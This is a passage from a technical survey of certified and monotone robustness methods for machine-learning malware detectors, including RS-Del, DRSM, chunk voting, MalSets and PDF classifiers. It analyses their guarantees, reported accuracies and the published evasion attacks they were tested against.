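| Rewritten programs | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten programs, noise in 10% of groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten programs, noise in 40% of groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The paper concludes that rewriting significantly degrades the ordinary detector, but its figures contradict this. The ordinary detector still caught almost all the malware that had only been rewritten, so the test cannot show that smoothing helps. The two detectors differ clearly only under the artificial noise, which resembles the noise used to train the smoothed detector and need not correspond to any program. PyMetaEngine also does not adapt its rewrites to the detector, which matters because Lucas and colleagues found that guided rewrites usually evade detection and random ones almost never do.

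Giri and colleagues do not check whether the rewritten programs lie within the certified radius. They report that most feature lists keep a cosine similarity of over 99%. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists and ignores their length. Two lists with an L2 length of 1,000 each and a similarity of 0.99 are about 141 apart in L2 distance.

The group also applied smoothing to MalConv, adding noise in the embedding space. After random corruption of 40% of the bytes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 65.54% and the smoothed network's only to 94.76%. The ordinary network still detected all the malware, and its errors were benign files classified as malicious, so this experiment does not test evasion either.

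### Where feature-space proofs can help

Norm-bounded proofs give exact information about the model, and for networks as small as the BODMAS ones, a developer gets it in half a second. Failed proofs can also be useful, because they can reveal differences between malware families that an average over all families would not show. In the Malimg tests at 2/255, NNV certified none of the images from Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I for any of the three networks, but it certified all the images from Skintrim.N, which had fewer training examples than either.

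To turn such a proof into protection for programs, a developer has to know which features each rewrite can change, and by how much. Another competition benchmark, safeNLP, suggests one approach. It starts with many rewordings of a sentence that keep its meaning, represents each as numbers, and tests verifiers on the smallest box containing them all. In 2025, α,β-CROWN verified 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A developer could build the same kind of box from rewritten versions of a program. The box would cover every version used to build it, but a guided attack may find a version outside it.

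For simple modifications, a developer can calculate the box instead. Suppose an attacker may append up to k bytes to a file of n bytes. The number of imported libraries stays the same, the size grows by at most k, and the share of bytes with any given value changes by at most k/(n + k). If the attacker appends 10,000 bytes to a file of 1,000,000, that limit is just under 0.01. A standard verifier can work with these ranges, and a proof would then hold for every choice of appended bytes. The developer would need a similar bound for every other feature that can change, such as the number of text strings in the file. Calculating these bounds is feasible for appended bytes but much harder for displaced instructions, which add a new section and change the code.

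## Certificates that count edited bytes

Edit distance counts the 512-byte shift described earlier as 512 insertions plus a few header changes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proves robustness for this distance. Other researchers certify much larger changes by dividing a file into pieces and counting how many an attacker can alter, but their proofs assume limits on where the changes occur.

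### Deleting bytes at random

RS-Del is randomized smoothing with deletion in place of Gaussian noise. It deletes each byte of a file independently with probability q, joins the remaining bytes and classifies the result with MalConv. It repeats this on many copies of the file and returns the majority label. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to compute a lower bound on the probability that MalConv assigns that label to a randomly shortened copy. They train MalConv on shortened files so that it can classify them.

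Defences that certify against byte edits by random deletion remove nearly all of a file. If each byte is deleted with probability q = 0.995, a 1 MiB file shrinks to about 5,200 bytes. The chance that two neighbouring bytes both survive is 1 in 40,000, so the network receives hardly any complete instructions.

Suppose a share p of the shortened copies gets the label "malicious", and an attacker overwrites r bytes. Now apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered file. With probability qʳ, the deletions remove all r altered positions. The two shortened files are then identical and get the same label. Only in the remaining cases, a share 1 − qʳ, can the labels differ, so the altered file's share of malicious votes is at least

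p − (1 − qʳ).

If the attacker inserts r bytes instead, the deletions remove all of them with probability qʳ and affect the rest of the file exactly as before. The malicious share is therefore at least qʳ·p, which is never below the bound for overwriting. Removing r bytes also does no more damage than overwriting them.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues gives the same bound, p − 1 + qʳ, for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The proof compares the two files through the longest sequence of bytes that appears in both in the same order. The majority label is safe as long as the bound is at least one half, so the certified radius is

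r = ln(3/2 − p) / ln q, rounded down.

This bound may be too pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues could identify the worst possible base classifier for Gaussian noise, but Huang and colleagues found this intractable for edit distance.

### The limit on the radius

With a unanimous vote (p = 1), the formula becomes ln(1/2)/ln q. At q = 0.995 this is 138 edits, and extra votes cannot raise it. With Gaussian smoothing, however, adding copies to a unanimous vote always extends the radius a little.

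Certifying a larger radius requires deleting more bytes. To certify 10,000 edits, the deletion probability q must be about 0.99993, which leaves about 73 bytes of a 1 MiB file, while a single MalConv filter reads 500. The number of bytes left depends on the share of the file that the certificate covers, not on the file's length. A certificate for changes to 1% of a file's bytes leaves about 69 bytes for the network to read.

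Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on Sleipnir2, a collection of about 69,500 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They tuned each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files.

| Bytes deleted | Bytes left of a 1 MiB file | Standard accuracy | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | about 105,000 | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
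| 97% | about 31,000 | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | about 10,500 | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | about 5,200 | 96.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | about 1,050 | 83.7% | 692 | 688 |

The median radius is almost as large as the formula allows, so the votes must be nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. A better network could therefore add very little to the median. At 99.5%, the median falls one edit short of the maximum because of sampling, since 4,000 unanimous votes prove only that p is at least 0.9993. Huang and colleagues accept a 5% chance of a false certificate, compared with the usual 0.1% for images, but the stricter setting would still give a radius of 137 when the vote is unanimous.

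At 99.5% deletion, certified accuracy is 91% for 128 edits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) quotes this figure and calls it insufficient because current attacks usually change thousands of bytes.

The 91% also comes from the easier of two data sets. On the harder one, VTFeed, which has about 278,000 files from the VirusTotal service, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% deletion and to 86.9% with 99% deletion. At 99% deletion, the radius cannot exceed 68. Huang and colleagues suggest that detection can still work after heavy deletion because some signals remain, such as file size and the frequency of each byte.

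Certification took about 17 seconds per file on Sleipnir2 at 95% deletion and 65 seconds on VTFeed at 97%. Most of this time probably went into deleting bytes rather than running the network. In a separate test on a 1 MB file with 99% deletion, making 1,000 shortened copies took 8.8 seconds and classifying them took 0.04 seconds. The deletion code was not optimised, so a better implementation could be much faster.

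### A lower threshold for malware

A detector can call a file malicious without a majority, for example if at least 5% of the copies get that label. The malicious label then holds until the attacker pushes the share below 5%. At 99.5% deletion, this rule raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 edits and cut the median for benign files from 137 to 10. Huang and colleagues adjusted the base network to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the detector missed about 7% of malware, as before.

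This is a good tradeoff, since attackers rarely want a harmless program to look malicious. A large radius around benign files can even be harmful, because it would cover changes like the earlier one-byte edit to the backup tool.

The radius of 578 edits covers the 512-byte shift and leaves only 66 edits for the headers. An attacker can exceed it by inserting 1,024 bytes instead.

RS-Del can also delete whole machine instructions, which a disassembler identifies beforehand. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius is again 137, but it now counts instructions, each of which may contain several bytes. This certificate does not always cover more than the byte-level one, because one inserted byte can change how the disassembler decodes many later instructions, and each changed instruction counts as an edit.

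### Against real modifications

Huang and colleagues ran published attacks against RS-Del with 97% deletion, which can certify a radius of at most 22 byte edits. The success rates below give Sleipnir2 first, then VTFeed. The displacement and slack attackers knew the network's weights, and the others saw only its scores.

| Modification | Median edit distance | Success against ordinary MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
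|---|---|---|---|
| Change unused header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6 / 1.0% | 0 / 0% |
| Change the old DOS header | 58 bytes | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Displace instructions | 17.2 KB | 73.8 / 94.1% | 56.7 / 74.5% |
| Fill unused gaps (slack) | 34.7 KB | 57.9 / 96.0% | 85.3 / 43.9% |
| Add sections from benign programs (GAMMA) | 2.10 MB | 99.2 / 76.2% | 54.1 / 100% |

The two attacks small enough to fall within a radius of 137 edited bytes hardly ever fooled the ordinary network. Displacement, the smallest of the successful attacks, edits more than 100 times that many bytes. RS-Del made displacement less successful, but it made the slack attack more successful on one data set and GAMMA more successful on the other.

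The 54.1% for GAMMA on Sleipnir2 also overstates the protection. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on files that GAMMA had built against ordinary MalConv, and 99.6% evaded detection. The direct attack on RS-Del must have searched poorly, since files that could evade the detector existed.

Huang and colleagues defend small radii by pointing to YARA, a widely used tool that detects malware with hand-written rules. In their sample, 83% of rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so 128 edits would be enough to evade most of those rules. The radius is therefore relevant to attackers who edit out a known signature, but attackers who target a neural network aren't limited to that many edits.

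### Voting by windows

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, allow the attacker many more changes but assume that they all lie in one contiguous stretch of the file. Their detector cuts a 2 MB input into n windows of equal length w, classifies each window with a version of MalConv and takes the majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. It uses no random sampling, so its certificates are deterministic.

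A stretch of b bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈b/w⌉ + 1

windows. The extra 1 allows for a stretch that begins partway through a window. Each touched window may switch its vote from malicious to benign, which reduces the malicious side's lead by two. The label is therefore safe if the lead is at least 2Δ.

For example, if a file is split into eight 256 KB windows, an attacker who overwrites a contiguous 200 KB can change at most two of them. If six windows are classified as malicious and two as benign, the attacker can at most force a 4–4 tie, and the file still counts as malicious. A 5–3 vote could become 3–5, so that result cannot be certified.

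Saha and colleagues tested the detector on programs collected in 2022. The certified accuracies below hold for any contiguous change no longer than one window, and the window size differs between rows.

| Windows | Window length | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MalConv | whole input | 98.61% | none |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
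| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Using more windows makes the vote harder to overturn but leaves less evidence in each window. The paper's text gives certified accuracies of 37% to 64% for a 200 KB change, which is inconsistent with its table, where no detector exceeds 53.97% on the test programs, even for changes that touch only two windows.

A few scattered edits can defeat the certificate. With eight windows, an attacker who changes one byte in each of five might overturn even a unanimous vote, whereas RS-Del can certify a file against 137 such changes. An insertion in the middle of a file also moves later content across window boundaries and may change every window that follows.

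In practice, the windows still helped against scattered changes. Displacement succeeded against MalConv on 89.5% of 200 malicious programs, and against the windowed detectors on 1% to 42%, depending on the number of windows. With 16 or more windows, no attack that used the network's weights succeeded more than about 5% of the time. These attacks followed the base classifier's gradients because a majority vote has none. An attack designed around the vote might do better.

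### Keeping inserted bytes in their own chunks

Gibert and colleagues use much shorter pieces, of 512 to 4,096 bytes, which they call chunks. Before cutting up a file, their detector pads the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk length. If an attacker adds a section, or adds bytes at the end of an existing one, the content of the other sections stays in the same chunks.

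An insertion of this type mostly adds votes and leaves the existing ones unchanged, so Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only Δ, compared with 2Δ for overwriting. Their condition for insertions is one vote too weak. Suppose a file consists of three 512-byte chunks, all labelled malicious, and the last holds 500 bytes of a section and 12 bytes of padding. For an insertion of 600 bytes, Δ is 3, so the file's three-vote lead is enough for a certificate. But if the attacker extends that section by 600 bytes, the new content replaces the padding in the last chunk and adds two more chunks. All three of these chunks may be labelled benign, and the file would then be classified as benign by three votes to two.

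Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 would fix this. Most insertions also need header changes, which the proof would have to count separately. These corrections matter little for a file with hundreds of chunks but could matter for small files.

The tests used 77,102 programs of up to 1 MB from the BODMAS collection. With 512-byte chunks and MalConv as the base network, standard accuracy was 96.06%, less than one percentage point below that of ordinary MalConv.

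| Size of the change, as a share of the original file | Certified accuracy, overwriting | Certified accuracy, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 91.57% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.06% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These are far larger changes than RS-Del can certify. Short chunks also help against scattered overwriting, since the proof depends only on how many chunks change. A vote that survives overwriting 40% of a 1 MiB file also survives single-byte changes in about 800 chunks. In a 100 KB file, it survives about 80, fewer than RS-Del's 137. RS-Del's remaining advantage is that it covers insertions and deletions anywhere, including the middle of a section, where they would shift the content of every later chunk in that section.

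On 500 malicious programs, inserting 4,096 bytes after the headers cut ordinary MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 35.6%. The chunk-based detector still caught 96.6%, all with a certificate. Against several insertion methods combined, it caught 85.2%, compared with 33.0% for ordinary MalConv. The attacks used a genetic algorithm with at most 50 steps, and none of them rewrote instructions.

Gibert and colleagues also report that their detector beats RS-Del, which caught 66.0% under the combined attack. But they set RS-Del's deletion probability to 3%, "as in their original papers", whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90% of the bytes. At 3% deletion, RS-Del's certified radius is zero even for a unanimous vote, so the comparison shows little about the published method.

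Chunk voting needs less computation than random deletion because each byte goes through the network only once. On an ordinary processor, it took 0.054 seconds per file, compared with 0.013 for MalConv without a defence.

### What the new measures achieve

A certificate that counts edits or chunks can cover a file that is longer than the original, and it no longer treats a shifted copy as an unrelated program. But the guarantee still covers only changes up to a certain size, and size is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is a reasonable proxy for effort because many attacks make small local changes one after another. That may be true of displacement, but GAMMA can copy megabytes from benign programs without analysing the malware's instructions.

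Gibert and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their defence. An attacker who adds as much content as the original file contains can supply half the votes. In their tests, the detection rate dropped sharply once the added benign content reached that size.

More recent work has not removed this limit. The feature-smoothing method of Giri and colleagues (2026) offers no guarantee in bytes. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors, including certifiable ones, all trained on the same data. It measures how many modified programs each detector still catches as the edit distance grows, up to attacks that inject megabytes. These tests use known attacks, so they don't guarantee robustness to others. Detectors built on expert-designed features did best on almost every measure, while most deep networks lost accuracy over time or under small changes.

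The benchmark also penalises slow detectors by giving each a speed score of e⁻ᵗ, where t is its average classification time. If t is in seconds, the chunk-based detector would score about 0.95 at 0.054 seconds, and RS-Del would score almost zero at the 8.8 seconds it needed for a 1 MB file. Ponte and colleagues adjust the other detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1% but leave the certifiable ones as they are, because they fear that adjusting them might interfere with the certificates. RS-Del doesn't need this precaution, since its proof holds for any base network and allows for different voting thresholds.

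## Detectors that stay robust however much is added

A certificate that counts edits or chunks stops helping once an attacker adds enough content. A monotone detector has no such limit, because the maliciousness score it gives a program never falls when one of the program's features rises. An attacker who can only raise features therefore cannot lower the score by adding content.

### The proof

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start from a list M of modifications that an attacker can make. Write P ≼ P′ if some sequence of these modifications turns program P into program P′. As before, φ(P) is the program's list of features. The detector computes a score f(φ(P)) and answers "malicious" if the score is at least a threshold τ. It is robust if, whenever P ≼ P′,

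f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The definition allows a modification to turn "benign" into "malicious". Two conditions are enough for robustness:

- no modification in M lowers any feature, so P ≼ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), feature by feature;
- the score never falls when features rise, so x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

To prove this, suppose P scores at least τ and P ≼ P′. Then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), so f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. This holds for every program and however much is added, so a developer doesn't need to compute a separate certificate for each new file.

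Suppose a detector scores each file as 0.2s + 0.01m + 2u, where s is the number of sections, m is the number of imported functions, and u is 1 if the file lacks a trusted signature and 0 if it has one. The threshold is 4. An attacker can easily add sections and imports, and can remove a signature, which raises u. An unsigned malicious program with 5 sections and 120 imports scores 1 + 1.2 + 2 = 4.2. Adding 3 sections and 200 imports raises its score to 6.8.

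An ordinary detector might have learned that benign programs import more functions, and score programs with 0.6s − 0.01m + 2.5u. It gives the original program a score of 4.3, but adding 40 unused imports lowers the score to 3.9, so the program passes as benign.

The constraint that makes the monotone detector robust also causes false alarms. An unsigned but harmless program with 8 sections and 320 imports has the same features as the enlarged malware, so it also scores 6.8. In general, a monotone detector that catches a malicious program must also flag every benign program whose feature values are all at least as high.

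### Features that an attacker can lower

The proof fails if a permitted modification lowers even one feature that the score depends on. Gimenez and colleagues give histograms as an example. Suppose a file has 1,000 bytes, 200 of which are 0xff. Appending 1,000 zeros cuts the share of 0xff from 20% to 10%, although the count stays at 200. EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs, contains such histograms.

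Replacing one system call with an equivalent one causes a similar problem. In the paper's example, an attacker swaps a call to CreateFile for a call to CreateFileEx. If the program had three calls to CreateFile and none to CreateFileEx, the counts become two and one. Their total is still three, so a detector could safely use the total.

Raw bytes are harder to handle. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the idea to MalConv by forbidding negative weights, which should have made appended content harmless, but later attacks still succeeded by appending bytes. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the failure to the embedding layer, which cannot be monotone even with non-negative weights. For example, if a detector pads short files to a fixed length, an appended byte replaces a padding value, and the byte's embedding may be lower than the padding's.

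### A converse that does not supply the features

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector on transformed features. Their construction orders feature lists by the score the robust detector already gives them.

A simpler version uses a single new feature, which is 1 if the robust detector outputs "malicious" and 0 if it outputs "benign". By the definition of robustness, no permitted modification can change this feature from 1 to 0. Using the detector's label instead of its score also avoids a gap in the published proof, which assumes that modifications never lower a robust detector's score. The definition allows the score to fall from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, if the threshold is 0.5.

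A developer can therefore consider only monotone detectors without, in principle, ruling out any robust one. But the developer can't use the theorem to find the right features, because its construction starts from a detector that is already robust.

### Forty hand-chosen features

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of a removed signature. They trained several models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs, using either these features or EMBER's. They then ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the model had detected.

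The paper measures accuracy by ROC AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. It does not report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. In the table, "resisted" is the share of programs for which every attack failed.

| Model | 40 features: AUC / resisted | EMBER: AUC / resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 / 100% | 91.6 / 82.0% |
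| Monotone neural network | 69.0 / 100% | 87.4 / 71.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3 / 99.0% | 97.5 / 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 / 100% | 92.7 / 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6 / 98.5% | 96.2 / 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 / 93.5% | 88.6 / 0% |

On EMBER, the monotone models were slightly less robust than their ordinary versions, because attackers can lower many of EMBER's features. With the 40 features, the monotone models resisted every attack, as the proof requires, but their AUC was 16 to 21 points lower than the ordinary versions'.

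The ordinary neural network, which has no proof of robustness, also resisted every attack on the 40 features. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from the choice of features. The attacks used only the detector's output and ran for a short time, so a stronger attack might have revealed a difference in robustness between the two networks.

### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, also from Gimenez and colleagues, is a neural network that learns a transformation of the features from example attacks. Each example yields a perturbation vector δ, which is the program's features after one modification minus its features before. The network's first layer, L, computes weighted sums of the original features, and training penalises any negative value in L(δ). The remaining layers form a monotone classifier.

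For the swapped system call, δ is −1 for CreateFile and +1 for CreateFileEx. A weighted sum with weights a and b changes by b − a, so training favours sums in which b is at least a, such as the plain total, where a = b = 1.

If an attacker makes n modifications with vectors δ₁, …, δₙ, the linearity of L gives

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

If the first layer gives no negative value for any perturbation vector, the attacker's modifications cannot lower any input to the monotone layers, so they cannot lower the score. ERDALT would therefore be guaranteed robust if those modifications produced only finitely many perturbation vectors, training included all of them, and the first layer met this condition for each one.

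Gimenez and colleagues call the detector only empirically robust because real examples cover just part of what attackers can do. Complete coverage is especially difficult with histograms, because appending the same bytes to different files changes a byte's share by different amounts.

All the defences in the next table use EMBER features. They had 1,033 attack examples to learn from.

| Defence | AUC | Resisted |
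|---|---|---|
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT without the monotone constraint | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Feature selection, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection, monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

Feature selection drops every feature that any of the examples lowered. With a random forest, it beats ERDALT on both measures, but a random forest is not monotone, so its robustness is not proven. Ordinary adversarial training reached an AUC of up to 97.6% and resisted about 95% of attacks. ERDALT can combine features that selection would discard, but it was not the best detector in this experiment.

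### Monotone detectors for Windows and Android

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built the feature list by hand for a data set of 1.1 million files, most of them malicious. They went through 13 categories of features, some recorded while the program ran, and asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They kept all or part of eight categories.

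Incer and colleagues first had to rewrite several features. An attacker can easily make a program load a library while running instead of listing it in the file, so they merged these two kinds of import into one feature. They also replaced the names of packers (tools that hide a program's contents) with a single feature for whether the program used one.

The resulting detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, averaged over five test periods. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9% false alarms. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security.

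*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applied the same principle to logs of a running program, so new lines can only raise the predicted probability that the program is malicious. This also suits real-time detection, because later harmless activity cannot cancel an alarm.

For Android apps, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the loss of accuracy with a detector called MalSets. Its features are text strings, such as the names of permissions. The detector processes them in three steps:

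1. A language model turns each string into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, and the detector keeps the highest of each value across all the app's strings.
3. A weighted sum with no negative weights gives the score.

An added string cannot lower a maximum, so the network in the second step needs no constraint. The detector can also process strings that did not exist when it was trained. In the test period, 85% of distinct strings were new.

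Herzog and colleagues measure accuracy by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the constraint on the last step, a relative loss of 20%. Three older types of detector lost 23%, 37% and 65% of their F1 when made monotone.

Five attacks that could each add as many as 100 pieces of benign code never evaded MalSets. The strongest attack evaded all but one of the ordinary detectors from earlier work at least 95% of the time. However, those detectors improved when they learned from some attacked apps that analysts labelled each month. The best unconstrained detector then reached an F1 of 36.7%, or 34.1% against a more persistent attacker, only about two to four points below MalSets.

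### Guarantees for changes to PDF files

Attackers can also delete content, and monotone detectors have little protection against that. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) certify robustness to both insertions and deletions. A PDF file is a tree of objects, and in their data the root has up to 42 branches. They measure a change by the number of these branches it affects, regardless of how much it alters within each one.

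The pages branch alone has 1,195 binary features. An attacker who sets them all to 1 can move the file an L2 distance of up to √1,195 ≈ 35, yet this counts as a change to one branch. The set of files the attacker can reach is still a simple box for a verifier, because under insertion each feature in the branch can only stay as it is or rise to 1, and all other features stay fixed. Chen and colleagues could therefore use certified training much like that for images, with a different box for each branch.

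The table gives the share of malicious test files with a proof against each type of change.

| Detector | False alarms | Insertion, one branch | Insertion, all branches | Deletion, one branch | Deletion, two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.25% | 49.82% |
| Monotone, 100 decision trees | 1.78% | 99.04% | 99.04% | 7.67% | 0% |
| Trained on one-branch changes | 0.56% | 91.86% | 0% | 99.68% | 85.28% |
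| Also trained on insertion everywhere | 1.89% | 99.00% | 88.99% | 99.03% | 58.58% |

Overall accuracy stayed above 99% for every detector, but false alarms rose by a factor of 8 to 27. That matters because a scanner usually checks far more harmless files than malicious ones.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the detectors without restricting the changes. Against the monotone detector, they moved the malicious code to another place in the file and deleted the original. Every file they attacked this way evaded detection, with at most ten features changed. They used a similar attack on the detector in the last row, but also spread the changes over many branches. After three weeks, that detector still caught 44% of the modified files.

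### Guarantees that hold for every input

A certificate for a PDF covers only that file, so new malware may not have one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, instead train detectors whose properties hold for every possible input. One such property is monotonicity. Another is that if a detector is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing any one feature that is easy for an attacker to change cannot reverse that classification.

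The detector is a collection of rules similar to decision trees. An exact verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property. If it finds one, training adjusts the rules to remove the violation, and the search starts again. The process ends when the verifier finds no violation or when training can find no rules that satisfy every constraint.

Chen and colleagues used prices on an underground market to decide which changes are expensive for spammers on Twitter. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers, so the detector may treat more followers as a sign of a genuine account.

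The spam account detector that had to satisfy five properties at once caught 81.6% of spam accounts with 2.4% false alarms, while an ordinary detector caught 87.0% with 2.3%. For websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, enforcing four properties kept detection at 100% but raised false alarms from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training with these properties took between 25 minutes and three days, while the ordinary detectors took one minute. Monotonicity alone can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On a data set of spam links, monotone boosted trees caught 99.4% with 1.7% false alarms, and ordinary ones caught 99.0% with 1.5%.

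### Whether the list of modifications is right

A monotone detector needs no search through cases and no noisy copies. If added content cannot lower any of its features, its guarantee holds even when an attacker adds megabytes of benign content, which defeats certificates based on edit distance. The developer has to list the possible modifications correctly, and no verifier can check that list against what attackers actually do.

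Some entries are doubtful. The 40 features of Gimenez and colleagues rely on the attacker not having the source code, which may be true of a criminal who rents malware but not of the person who wrote it. Herzog and colleagues leave out removal and obfuscation, and call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. Rewriting a program's instructions replaces byte patterns instead of only adding them, so no guarantee that assumes pure addition covers it.

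Other entries can become wrong later. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not obtain a signature from a trusted company, and limited the detector to well-known signers to make that assumption more likely to hold. Microsoft reports that several malware families, including the ransomware LockerGoga, carried certificates that Windows trusts, and that attackers often get them by impersonating registered businesses. Signing malware with a stolen certificate from a listed signer would lower a feature that the proof assumes can only rise. Microsoft's own monotone models avoid this problem by ignoring signatures.

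Developers can limit the loss of accuracy by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and flagging a file if either detector flags it. Incer and colleagues caught 73% of malware this way with about 1% false alarms, nearly as much as with the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56%, and the robustness guarantee covers only those programs. Microsoft has run monotone models alongside the other classifiers in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. It says one of them blocks malware that every other model misses on about 200,000 devices a month.
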